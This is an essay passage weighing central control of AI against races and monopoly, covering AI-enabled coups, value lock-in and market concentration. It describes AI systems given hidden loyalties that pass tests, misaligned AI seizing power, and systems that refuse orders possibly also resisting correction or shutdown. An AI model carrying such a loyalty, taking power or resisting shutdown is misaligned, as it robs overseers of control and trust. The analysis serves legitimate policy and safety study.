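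Thiel also says that the twenty-first-century Antichrist will be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* asks why a tyrant would halt the technology that had made him powerful. A would-be dictator has more use for advanced AI than for a ban on it. We should probably be more afraid of a central controller that keeps the most powerful systems for itself than of one that lets nobody build them, including itself. But the surveillance needed to enforce a complete ban could still be abused.

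### Who gains from the warning?

In the Hoover interview, Robinson summed up Thiel's idea of the Antichrist as someone who will "scare people and then offer to save them", and Thiel agreed. This is the motive version of the objection in its purest form, because the person who raises the alarm is the one who will get the power.

Yet Thiel does not attribute that motive to the real people he names. In his lectures he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. That misstates Bostrom's position, since he rejects a general halt to technology. According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Thiel sees the legionnaires as naive people who unwittingly help build institutions that a tyrant could later use. If they are sincere and stand to gain nothing, the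 accusation is about what others might do with those institutions, which is the ratchet version again.

The objection is stronger against companies. A leading AI company that asks for strict rules may be hoping that smaller rivals can't afford to follow them, and critics suspect that an agreed slowdown would work as a cartel. That is a reason to give less weight to what such companies say, but not to ignore it.

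Suppose a company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, because warnings also bring it useful regulation. A researcher with nothing to gain would warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real but only 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. Someone who initially thought the danger 20 per cent likely should raise that to about 27 per cent after hearing only the company's warning, or to about 69 per cent after hearing only the researcher's. The figures are invented, but they show that a self-interested warning is weak evidence for a danger, not evidence against it. An argument that anyone can check, like the payoff table for Alpha and Beta, doesn't need to be discounted for the motives of whoever makes it.

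Thiel's critics have turned the accusation on him. Lichtenberg calls his Antichrist a portrait of "everyone who would constrain his portfolio". Causeur's *L'Antéchrist, c'est les autres*, a French commentary on the lecture series, points out that Thiel still has a stake in OpenAI and that Palantir sells surveillance tools to the Pentagon and to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It concludes that Thiel is building the technical foundations of the worldwide totalitarian system he fears.

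Some of the criticism also goes too far. Lichtenberg presents *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which Thiel and Sam Wolfe published in First Things, as an attack on the people who regulate technology. The essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and his rivalry with the theologian Hans Küng. It mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of things young people fear.

Thiel's interests don't refute his fear of world government, just as the AI companies' interests don't refute their fear of a race. Causeur, citing CNN, also reports that in July 2026, after Pope Leo XIV had called for the "disarming" of AI, Thiel said the pope was working for the Chinese communists. Even if the pope were, that would not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

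The motive version of the objection therefore fails as an argument against central control. It is more useful as advice about who should hold the power. Kant's remark that every ruler wants peace under his own rule is a good reason to be wary of anyone who argues that the world needs a controller and also wants to be that controller.

### Powers with limits

These objections get much of their force from imagining a controller with nobody above or outside it. Thiel told Robinson that a world state would be "a power with no check" and compared it to East Germany with no escape. That doesn't describe a national regulator in a country where ministers can lose elections and citizens can move abroad. Carlsmith, though wary, thinks building biological weapons in a basement should be illegal and regulating nuclear weapons is fine. He says that if the reasons behind those rules turn out to apply to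 AI, we should follow them there too.

Kant offers some support to defenders of limited power. He wrote that the problem of organizing a state can be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent," by setting their selfish aims against each other so that they behave in public as if they had none. A limited authority over AI could work on the same principle, with separate bodies to write the rules, inspect laboratories and hear appeals. It wouldn't depend on a wise or selfless controller, so it would answer the motive objection and part of the epistemic one.

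Kant also proposed an alternative to universal monarchy. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* describes it as a federation whose members would protect one another from outside attack and stay out of one another's internal disputes. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant expected it to grow gradually as other states chose to join. *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, a 2004 study of the essay, connects his fear of despotism with a state of states formed by coercion. On that reading, his case against world monarchy doesn't rule out every authority above the state.

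To do much about AI, however, a federation would need at least some right to inspect laboratories on its members' territory, because the dangerous work would happen there. Robinson asked Thiel about a similar proposal for limits from the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who accepts very large governments so long as the smallest capable unit handles each problem, a principle known as subsidiarity. Thiel replied that subsidiarity is good in theory, but that once people treat a danger as absolute, all decisions move to the top and nobody leaves them to "the city of Palo Alto". He said an authority would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI.

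Whether he is right depends largely on what it takes to build such a system. If building one takes huge data centres, an authority can inspect those and leave everybody else alone. If ordinary computers are enough, the authority would have to watch almost everyone, and its limits would mean very little.

Suppose, again for illustration, that inspectors' powers stayed narrow and that this left a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 4 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship. Suppose the corresponding chances are 4 and 8 per cent under a full controller, and 10 and 3 per cent in a race. The inspectors are then better than the controller if dictatorship is more than half as bad as catastrophe, and better than the race if it is less than four times as bad. Most people would probably put it somewhere between those values. But the result depends on the 4 per cent figure, which assumes that the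 limits on the inspectors' powers hold.

The epistemic and ratchet versions of the objection both succeed against Alexander's Gardener, because the Gardener would impose one set of values and nobody could ever remove it. The comparative version would also succeed unless disaster were almost certain without the Gardener, as Alexander believes. The epistemic version is much weaker against a limited authority that voters or member states can dismiss, and the comparative version may even favour such an authority. The ratchet version remains a serious objection, because an authority that voters can dismiss in its first year may have gathered enough information and force by its twentieth to refuse to step down.

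## How could a central controller become a permanent tyranny?

A ruler who refuses to step down needs many other people to go along with it. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and put the politician Wolfgang Kapp in power. Civil servants wouldn't carry out his orders, workers across Germany went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

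Today a central controller would depend on soldiers, officials and workers, but advanced AI could reduce that dependence. Armed robots and drones could replace soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems could process tax returns, write regulations and read intercepted messages, which now takes large numbers of officials, any of whom might resign or talk to a journalist. If AI and robots also produced most of the country's wealth, the government would lose little from a general strike and have less reason to keep people educated or content.

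According to a similar analysis cited in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), today's distribution of power depends on economies and states needing people's labour, thought and consent. Strikes, consumer choices and votes may all lose force as AI replaces what people contribute.

A plot also becomes easier to hide if AI can replace most of the people it needs. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. With ten people, it is about 90 per cent. These figures are invented, and real conspirators choose one another carefully, but a smaller group is still much less likely to give itself away.

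No government could run on AI alone today. But a ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone, only enough of the people who might refuse.

### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI more capable than people to seize power, including in an established democracy.

The most overt way is for a leader to build an AI workforce that follows their orders over the law and anyone else's orders. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with such systems, perhaps arguing, reasonably, that they were cheaper and kept troops out of danger. That leader would then need few people's support to seize power. Even a small number of systems might be enough, since Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

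This is easier with one developer, because the leader has only one company's managers to persuade or threaten. If an army bought from four developers, one of them might have trained its systems to reject unlawful orders. But a government could make obedience a condition of its contracts, and the developers might all accept it for fear of losing the contracts to a rival. That would be a multipolar trap too, so having several developers gives only limited protection.

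Someone inside an AI developer could also give a system a hidden loyalty. The system would pass its tests and appear to serve its users, but once an army or ministry relied on it, it would act for the person who had tampered with it. Because developers use AI to help build the next AI, the loyalty could pass to later models without further tampering. If a country has one developer, the same compromised model may run in every ministry, and nobody outside the company has comparable AI to examine it with. With several developers, more insiders could try this, but each would reach fewer institutions.

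The remaining route is exclusive access, in which the heads of an AI project, or the officials who oversee it, could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. This requires no tampering, since a system that does what its operators ask would be enough. When a rival developer is six months behind, other people will soon have similar tools and can use them to detect or resist a plot. Merging the developers removes that rival, so the advantage might last for years.

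The risk from these routes depends on what the central controller does. An inspectorate that can forbid training but trains no models itself has no superior AI to withhold from others and no models in which to hide a loyalty. A single project that trains every frontier model and also supplies the army is exposed to all three routes. An inspectorate could become more like that project if it exempted its own laboratories from the rules, and a government might well demand such an exemption for national security.

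The good motives of a central controller's founders offer little protection, because others could take it over long after the founders retire. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours warns that the monitoring and enforcement needed to stop people from misusing dangerous technologies could centralize power, and that totalitarians could then capture the institutions involved.

Someone who used AI for a coup might not end up in charge. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI systems to take power for them and would struggle to have people control those systems at the same time, so misaligned AI could easily take power for itself. This risk should worry a careful plotter, but an overconfident one might go ahead anyway.

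### Succession and outside rivals

Leaders who take power in a coup may not keep it, and most dictatorships have ended or changed. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control nearly every part of its people's lives, could last much longer than those of the twentieth century. He first summarized his reasoning on the economics site Econlib (2005).

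Caplan thinks a totalitarian state's survival depends mainly on succession. After Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976, their successors soon relaxed the terror but kept one-party rule. A regime that wants its next leaders to be true believers has to shield them from outside ideas. But shielding them makes the country fall dangerously behind its rivals, so the regime has to expose them to influences that may weaken their faith. Totalitarian states face this dilemma as long as freer states exist beside them.

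A world government could isolate everybody without falling behind rivals, because it would have none. Caplan therefore sees great danger in any technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and in political movement towards world government. Advanced AI could be such a technology. A dictator could use it to test possible heirs for signs of doubt, or leave the government to AI systems with instructions to continue the same policies.

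One of the main objections in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that nobody could emigrate from a world government. The chance to leave also protects many people who stay, because a regime that is losing its doctors and engineers has a reason to treat the rest better. That reason would be much weaker if AI could do the work of doctors and engineers.

Caplan's argument applies most strongly to a controller of the whole world. A national controller would still have foreign rivals, and some of its people could leave. A treaty that let one body control AI everywhere would fall in between, because states would remain independent but none could build stronger AI than the body allowed.

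### Copying, error correction and enforcement

The physicist Jess Riedel defines value lock-in using Bostrom's concept of a singleton. In his definition, reported in *What is lock-in*, an AGI singleton locks in its values if they don't change over time. He and two other researchers later explained how this might be possible.

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values perfectly, far into the future. The paper also argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that competently pursued those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

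The first claim rests on computers' ability to copy information exactly. Written constitutions can survive for centuries, but judges and officials reinterpret them, and each generation learns them a little differently. An AI system could store the founders' values in far more detail than any document, and officials could ask it how the founders would have wanted to handle an unforeseen case. If the system's behaviour began to drift, its operators could restore the original from a stored copy.

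Error correction protects a regime's original values from change. A regime could keep five copies of its values, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Every year, machines would compare the copies and replace any that differed from the majority. This would fail only if at least three copies became corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in 100,000. With fifteen copies, at least eight would have to fail together, and the chance drops to about six in ten trillion. The values would then almost certainly survive for a million years. For an odd number *n* of copies and a yearly failure rate *p*, the yearly chance that the majority fails is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *n*.

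This depends on the failures being unrelated. A mistake in the founders' original instructions would be in all fifteen copies, and a fault in the software that compares them might be too. Error correction also preserves mistaken instructions as reliably as correct ones, which is good reason to fear its use by people who are wrong about what matters.

The second claim is that AI systems sharing the stored values could run the police, the army and the administration, and could check one another for signs of change. The regime would then no longer depend on an ageing leader or on young officers who might think differently from their commanders. Finnveden and colleagues allow that most of the world's economic and military powers might create such an institution willingly, without a coup, and give it the means to defend itself. So a well-intentioned treaty body could also become permanent.

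The paper claims that lock-in is possible, but not how likely it is that anyone will try it and succeed. Cold Takes, which argues that this century may shape the very long-term future, called lock-in one of the weakest parts of its own case in *Weak point in “most important century”*. The post described the blog's treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy", and at the time only Riedel's informal notes supported it. The paper, which came later, fills much of that gap, but its argument is still about machines that nobody has built.

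The argument also depends on AI reliably doing what its makers want. A ruler who can't solve this alignment problem can't lock in their own values, although a misaligned system might lock in its own aims by the same means. Permanent human tyranny is therefore mainly a danger if alignment succeeds. A controller that slowed AI down until alignment worked would reduce the risk of misaligned AI, which is what people who fear the AI race mostly worry about, but it could make a lasting dictatorship easier to build.

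### What the estimates measure

In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves a good deal of guesswork, and the estimate is almost two decades old.

Caplan's 5 per cent is an average over futures with and without a world government. If a world government had a one in five chance of forming, and nearly all the danger came from it, the chance of lasting tyranny under one would be about 25 per cent. The one in five is only an illustration, but it shows why Caplan fears that people who propose world government as protection against other global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for something worse.

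80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address the world's largest problems, doesn't think a locked-in totalitarian regime is particularly likely. It would have to overcome serious technical difficulties and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. But these obstacles are greatest for a single state trying to dominate others, and a global institution that already had the power to enforce its rules would face less resistance from outside.

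The figures in Saeri and colleagues' study are much higher. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so 80 rated "power centralization". Each of the 80 divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

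The table compares their average ratings for power centralization with those for competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI.

| | Severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power centralization** | 3.47 | 18% | 11% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 17% | 7% |

The experts thought the two dangers were about equally serious, but they expected cost-effective measures to do more against the race. If they are right, ordinary regulation might make the race much safer but leave most of the danger from concentrated power in place, which would weaken the case for accepting more concentration to stop the race. But the comparison is rough, because the uncertainty ranges for the two 2030 forecasts without new measures overlap almost completely, at 12 to 25 per cent for power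 centralization and 12 to 22 per cent for competitive dynamics. Different, partly overlapping groups of experts also rated the two risks. The researchers didn't define the "pragmatic measures", so experts may have imagined different policies.

The 18 per cent estimate covers outcomes less severe than a permanent dictatorship. The study defines power centralization as AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unfair distribution and greater inequality. One expert explained their rating by noting that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, a US stock index, now make up 38 per cent of it. An outcome could count as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than US$100 billion. On the scale for democratic norms, an "authoritarian takeover" is rated severe, one level below catastrophic, which requires "global democratic collapse or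 authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

The experts weren't proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent (about 64 people), behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. The 64 are fewer than the 80 who claimed expertise in it, so the result doesn't show how far the concern extends beyond those specialists. Many of the 64 may also have been thinking more about rich companies than tyrants.

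Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over a thousand years, comes to about 0.03 per cent for any five-year period, roughly one seven-hundredth of the Delphi figure. Most of that difference is probably because Caplan was estimating the chance of a world tyranny lasting a thousand years, while the Delphi figure covers a very broad category of harm. Neither figure provides the probability needed for the break-even comparison between dictatorship and catastrophe.

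### Could anything still stop it?

The most hopeful reply is that most past totalitarian regimes either fell or became less harsh. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union loosened its controls and then broke up, and China's government became much less brutal after Mao. North Korea is the main exception. The same family has ruled it for three generations, since 1948, despite having a far richer rival just across the border. The regime has survived without advanced AI, so Caplan's dilemma doesn't bring down every such regime quickly.

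All these regimes had mortal leaders, human soldiers and foreign neighbours, so they are weak evidence about a regime without those soldiers or neighbours. They still give reason to distrust confident claims that a regime will last forever, because rulers and their enemies have often misjudged how stable a government was. People would have their best chance of resisting early, while the controller still needed them, so a country that waited for clear proof of tyranny might object too late.

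A constitution could limit a controller from the start, for example by giving it a fixed term and letting courts overrule its decisions. But constitutions work because people act on them. In 1974, the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations, and he complied and then resigned, partly because he had lost the support of his own party in Congress. If AI systems ran the police and the administration, a court's ruling would have force only if those systems obeyed it.

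The machinery that could preserve a dictator's values could also preserve a liberal constitution, and some people might welcome that. They would have to decide whether later generations could amend it. A ban on amendments would lock in the founders' mistakes, including any they could not see, but if amendments were allowed, an aspiring tyrant could use them to remove limits on their power, as elected leaders have sometimes done.

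The most direct safeguard against AI-enabled coups is to build AI systems that refuse to help with them. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, along with auditing systems for hidden loyalties, giving several independent parties access to the strongest systems, and having governments buy from more than one developer. A robot that rejected an order to fire on a parliament would restore the protection that Soviet soldiers provided in 1991. It might even be more reliable than soldiers, who can be coerced by threats to their families.

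Requiring AI systems to refuse unlawful orders raises two difficulties. First, whether an order is lawful can be unclear in a crisis, and a ruler who controls the legislature can make almost any order lawful. A ban on helping anyone seize or keep power unconstitutionally would cover more cases, but the system would need to judge which side was breaking the constitution. Second, people worried about misaligned AI want systems that let their operators correct them or switch them off. A system that can refuse its government might also refuse correction, and it may be hard to tell from the outside whether it is protecting a constitution or its own aims. Developers could reduce this conflict by training systems to decline harmful tasks without resisting shutdown, but a ruler could then switch off any system that refused and order a more obedient one, if a developer was willing to build it.

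So this protection depends on who controls the training. A legislature could require the developer to publish the rules it gives its models and could let outside auditors test whether the models follow them. To find a well-hidden loyalty, the auditors would probably need AI about as capable as the system they were testing. If only one developer had such AI, the auditors would have to borrow it from the company they were auditing.

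## Does competition between AI companies end in monopoly anyway?

A country could end up with a single AI developer even if no government merged the others, because one company might win all the customers. If competition usually ended that way, the objection to a central controller would be much weaker, because people who refused a public controller would get a private one they couldn't vote out.

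### Why one company might be enough

The economic argument goes back to Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that companies can adapt to many tasks. Training GPT-4, the best at the time, cost OpenAI an estimated $100 million or more. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and Altman estimated that the computing for a ChatGPT conversation cost a few cents.

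The more customers a company has, the less it spends on training per customer. Five companies that train equally good models pay for the training five times, where one company would pay once. A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could, and water pipes are the usual example. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They expected fierce competition among weaker models, which need fewer chips and less specialized staff.

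The number of AI companies that can survive depends on how much customers pay as well as on training costs. Suppose customers pay all the companies together $12 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each company must spend $2 billion a year on training to keep up with the frontier. Then at most six companies can cover their costs, because the limit is the first amount divided by the second. If training costs triple every year while the first amount only doubles, there is room for four companies after one year, two after two years and one after three. If both triple, there is always room for six.

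*F* has been growing very fast. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. At that rate, the $130 million of computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 would have become nearly $4 billion by 2026. *M* is much harder to predict. Investment banks and consultancies have projected that AI could underpin 7 to 10 per cent of the world economy within a decade, while the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would add only 0.07 per cent a year to growth. If Acemoglu is right, a monopoly on AI would be worth little.

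Safety rules can also reduce the number of companies. In the example, if audits and testing added $1 billion a year to each company's $2 billion, there would be room for four companies instead of six. This is not an argument against the rules, but a regulator who wants both safety and many developers may have to pay some of the cost or exempt smaller companies.

### Chips, data and owners

A newcomer with plenty of money may still be unable to buy the chips and electricity it needs. In February 2024 the bank Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. According to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. Companies that already have sites with power can carry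 on while a newcomer waits.

Users also help an AI company because their conversations become training data. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek thought this effect was fairly small. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which it can become decisive, depending on how much new data improve an AI model compared with how quickly old data lose their value.

A simplified version shows why there is a threshold. Suppose a company is 10 points ahead of its rival, and ageing takes away 30 per cent of the lead each year. If data from its extra users add 40 per cent, the lead grows to 11 points and then to 12.1. If they add only 20 per cent, the lead shrinks to 9 points and then to 8.1. Above the 30 per cent threshold, the market tips towards one company even if nobody behaves unfairly, so the paper favours a tax on data or compulsory sharing.

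Because cloud companies have ties to AI developers, the industry has fewer independent rivals than it seems to. By November 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI. Alphabet had invested in Anthropic, a rival of its own Google DeepMind, and so had Amazon. Nvidia had stakes in OpenAI, Mistral and several other companies that need its chips. When OpenAI raised money in October 2024, it insisted that the investors not invest in its rivals.

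Large companies also absorbed small ones without formally buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google DeepMind made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how John D. Rockefeller built his oil empire partly by negotiating preferential railway rates, which helped him destroy his rivals. A cloud company could do something similar by charging a developer it partly owns less for computing than it charges that developer's rivals.

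A developer could also use its own AI to widen its lead. Vipra and Korinek expected that if models learned to improve themselves even a little, only companies that invested still more would gain lasting advantages. But rivals with models nearly as good would get most of the same help, so this favours the leader only if its lead is already large or its rivals are short of chips. If an intelligence explosion gave one project dominance, market shares would hardly matter.

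### What happened after 2023

When Vipra and Korinek circulated their argument in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard on which users compare two models' answers to the same request. They described "fierce competition" but still thought economies of scale might lead to concentration later.

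The leading models were also close together. LMSYS rates models with the system developed for chess, in which a model that is Δ points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's best model was 54 points ahead of Anthropic's, which was in fourth place, so it would win only about 58 per cent of comparisons between the two.

The lead also changed hands. Anthropic held it briefly in March 2024, and Google DeepMind took it from OpenAI in early August before OpenAI regained it with an update. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its model was among the top three. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter, though very few people can spend that much.

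Cheap imitation explains less of how rivals caught up than some people expected. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from competitors, partly because a small model trained on a large one's answers could come close to it. But Vipra and Korinek cited research showing that imitation models did well on general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the originals. Rivals did catch up, as the engineer had suggested they could, but xAI and the others at the very top did so with expensive models of their own.

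In less than 20 months, OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text with its GPT-4 series by 92 per cent. Korinek and Vipra compare the market to Bertrand competition, in which firms with interchangeable products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit. This is very good for customers but leaves companies little money for training. In the earlier example, a price war shrinks the $12 billion, and with it the number of companies that can survive. So falling prices are a sign of rivalry now, but they don't mean it will last. The companies most likely to outlast a price war are those with another source of income, such as Google, or a rich partner.

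Open-weight models make it harder for any company that outlasts its competitors to raise prices. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. Even a company with no rival at the frontier couldn't charge much more than the cost of running the best open model plus whatever extra customers would pay for its own model's better quality.

In 2023 open models were clearly behind the leaders. In November 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 had an LMSYS score of 1267, a little more than halfway from the original GPT-4's 1186 to the 1340 of OpenAI's latest model. By the formula used for chess ratings, it would beat the original GPT-4 about 61 per cent of the time and lose to the latest model about 60 per cent of the time.

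But open models depend on a developer willing to pay for training and give away the result. Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its business, and it had started too late to sell a leading model of its own. A developer that catches up has less reason to give its models away. OpenAI moved the other way and released open-weight models in August 2025, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* also predicts that AI will become something like the electricity grid, with several suppliers selling at close to cost. The comparison only partly supports its case, because power stations often compete, but the wires that carry the electricity are a textbook natural monopoly, and governments regulate their owners.

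### The market in July 2026

Akimitsu measures every stage of the supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The table gives his figures as of July 2026, along with the number of equal firms that would produce each score (10,000 divided by the score).

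| Stage | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use of frontier models** | 19% for the largest provider | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| **Cloud computing** | 63% for the largest three together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| **Fast memory for AI chips** | about 57% for the largest supplier | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| **Advanced chip packaging** | 90% for TSMC of Taiwan | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| **Machines that print the most advanced chips** | 100% for ASML of the Netherlands | about 10,000 | 1 |

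The first row probably makes the market look more open than it is. Its data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and whose users probably find it easy to switch. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and firms that have their own contracts with AI companies. It also measures use rather than revenue. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity that month, but anyone can download such a model free, so heavy use may bring its developer little income.

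Spending has looked much more concentrated. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39 per cent of the money spent on generative AI, Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, received 30 per cent, and Google DeepMind received 7 per cent. These three shares alone give an index of 2,470, or 4,810 if Microsoft and OpenAI count as one supplier, both far above the 1,800 mark. But the market was then worth only about $3 billion, and those shares are weak evidence of who earns the money in 2026.

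Many companies develop frontier AI models, but most of them are in China or the United States. Akimitsu uses a count of frontier models by the research organization Epoch AI. By developer, the concentration index was only about 490 in 2025, equivalent to 20 equal firms. Chinese organizations released 79 of that year's 164 models, and American ones released 68. By country, the index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. The Chinese and American governments therefore have legal power over most of the competing companies. Either government could take central control of a large part of the industry by passing a law, even if no company won the market.

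Control of the supply chain is another route to monopoly. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in tiny amounts. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would add only 0.9 per cent to that cost. A cut in supply would be far worse, because the chip can't be made without gallium. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. American export controls on chips put similar pressure on China. Competition law has little power over such suppliers, since they are often foreign or state-controlled.

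### Losing power without a winner

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition itself could take power away from nearly everybody, even if nobody plots it and AI makes no sudden leap in ability. If this is right, preventing any one company from winning is not enough to keep people safe from domination, as the discussion so far has assumed.

The argument rests on the same premise as the earlier discussion of tyranny, that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national income. If AI does the work, most of that pay stops, and so does much of the spending through which people influence what companies produce.

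Competition would drive the shift from human to AI control. Suppose one bank has an employee approve every loan, which takes a day, and another lets an AI system decide in a minute. Customers prefer the second bank, so the first must also let AI decide or lose its business, even if its managers are sure that human judgement is better for society. This is a multipolar trap in which competitors sacrifice human control. States are in the same position, because a government that keeps people in charge of its army and administration may fall behind one that doesn't.

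Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relied on taxes from AI companies to one that relies on oil revenue and so can ignore the public. Norway did remain a democracy after it found oil, but it was already a democracy with strong institutions, and it went on taxing its citizens.

People might not notice the loss at first. In the milder version, they get richer but make a smaller share of the decisions. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, until even necessities become hard to afford.

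Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and public opinion may not keep one another in check, because a remedy in one can reduce people's power in another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be safe from poverty, but they would depend on a government that needed nothing from them. The companies would also spend part of their profits on influencing that government. The researchers concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this loss of power.

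The philosopher Petr Jedlička disputes the forecast in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objecting that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out feedback that would slow them down. People react to what they expect by organizing, striking, passing laws and refusing to use things. Just as a rumour of failure can ruin a sound bank, the expectation of powerful AI could set off a political upheaval before the AI arrives. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

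This is a good reason to doubt that people would gradually and quietly lose their power, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep it. Jedlička himself says that social conflict could make the future branch, reverse or change suddenly, and a sudden change could be for the worse. He is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that companies and states would have growing means to overcome that resistance.

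He also uses a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. A society that can decide together has that choice, but the slow bank has to go through the door because its rival has. So the disagreement is about whether people can act together in time, and they would have the best chance while the economy still needs them.

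Another reply is that power will pass to the owners of AI systems, not to the machines. That may well be true at first. But an owner who checked every decision would be as slow as the bank with its loan officers, and might lose to owners who checked nothing. More hopefully, ordinary people could use AI to follow politics, organize and bargain. That would help if they could afford systems about as good as those of the companies and ministries they were dealing with, which cheap open-weight models make more likely.

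A central controller would have one advantage here because it could require human decisions everywhere, so no company would lose business to a less careful rival. But a controller that ran on AI wouldn't need people's work either.

### How the market evidence bears on the objection

The evidence to date favours open rivalry among the companies that make models, something like an oligopoly in cloud computing, and near-monopoly in chip packaging and the machines that print chips. The lead that one company held in 2023 did not last. The argument that we may as well choose a public controller now, because competition will end in one company anyway, relies on a forecast that has done badly so far. The forecast could still come true if training costs outgrow revenue. Early signs would be rising prices, companies no longer trying to build frontier models, and open models falling further behind.

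If a private monopoly formed, it would end the trap that Alpha and Beta were in, because no rival would be pushing the winner to hurry. Vipra and Korinek accept that such a company might take more care over safety. But an error in its model could spread to every industry that used the model, and the company could cut off any customer that depended on it. They suggest regulating such companies like public utilities, with rules on price, safety and equal access. A private company would still have central control, but a public body would limit it.

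The earlier comparison of disasters used invented figures, including a 3 per cent chance that the race ends in dictatorship. If rivalry tended strongly towards a single power and that chance were 6 per cent, the break-even value would rise from 120 to 300 per cent, and the case for a controller would be much stronger. The number of AI companies in 2026 is no reason to raise the figure.

But critics of central control can't use the number of AI companies to measure how widely power is spread. Twenty developers can't each refuse an order if they all depend on the same few chip suppliers and answer to the same two governments. A government that controlled one of those suppliers could decide who got advanced chips, and so who built advanced AI, even while all twenty were still competing.

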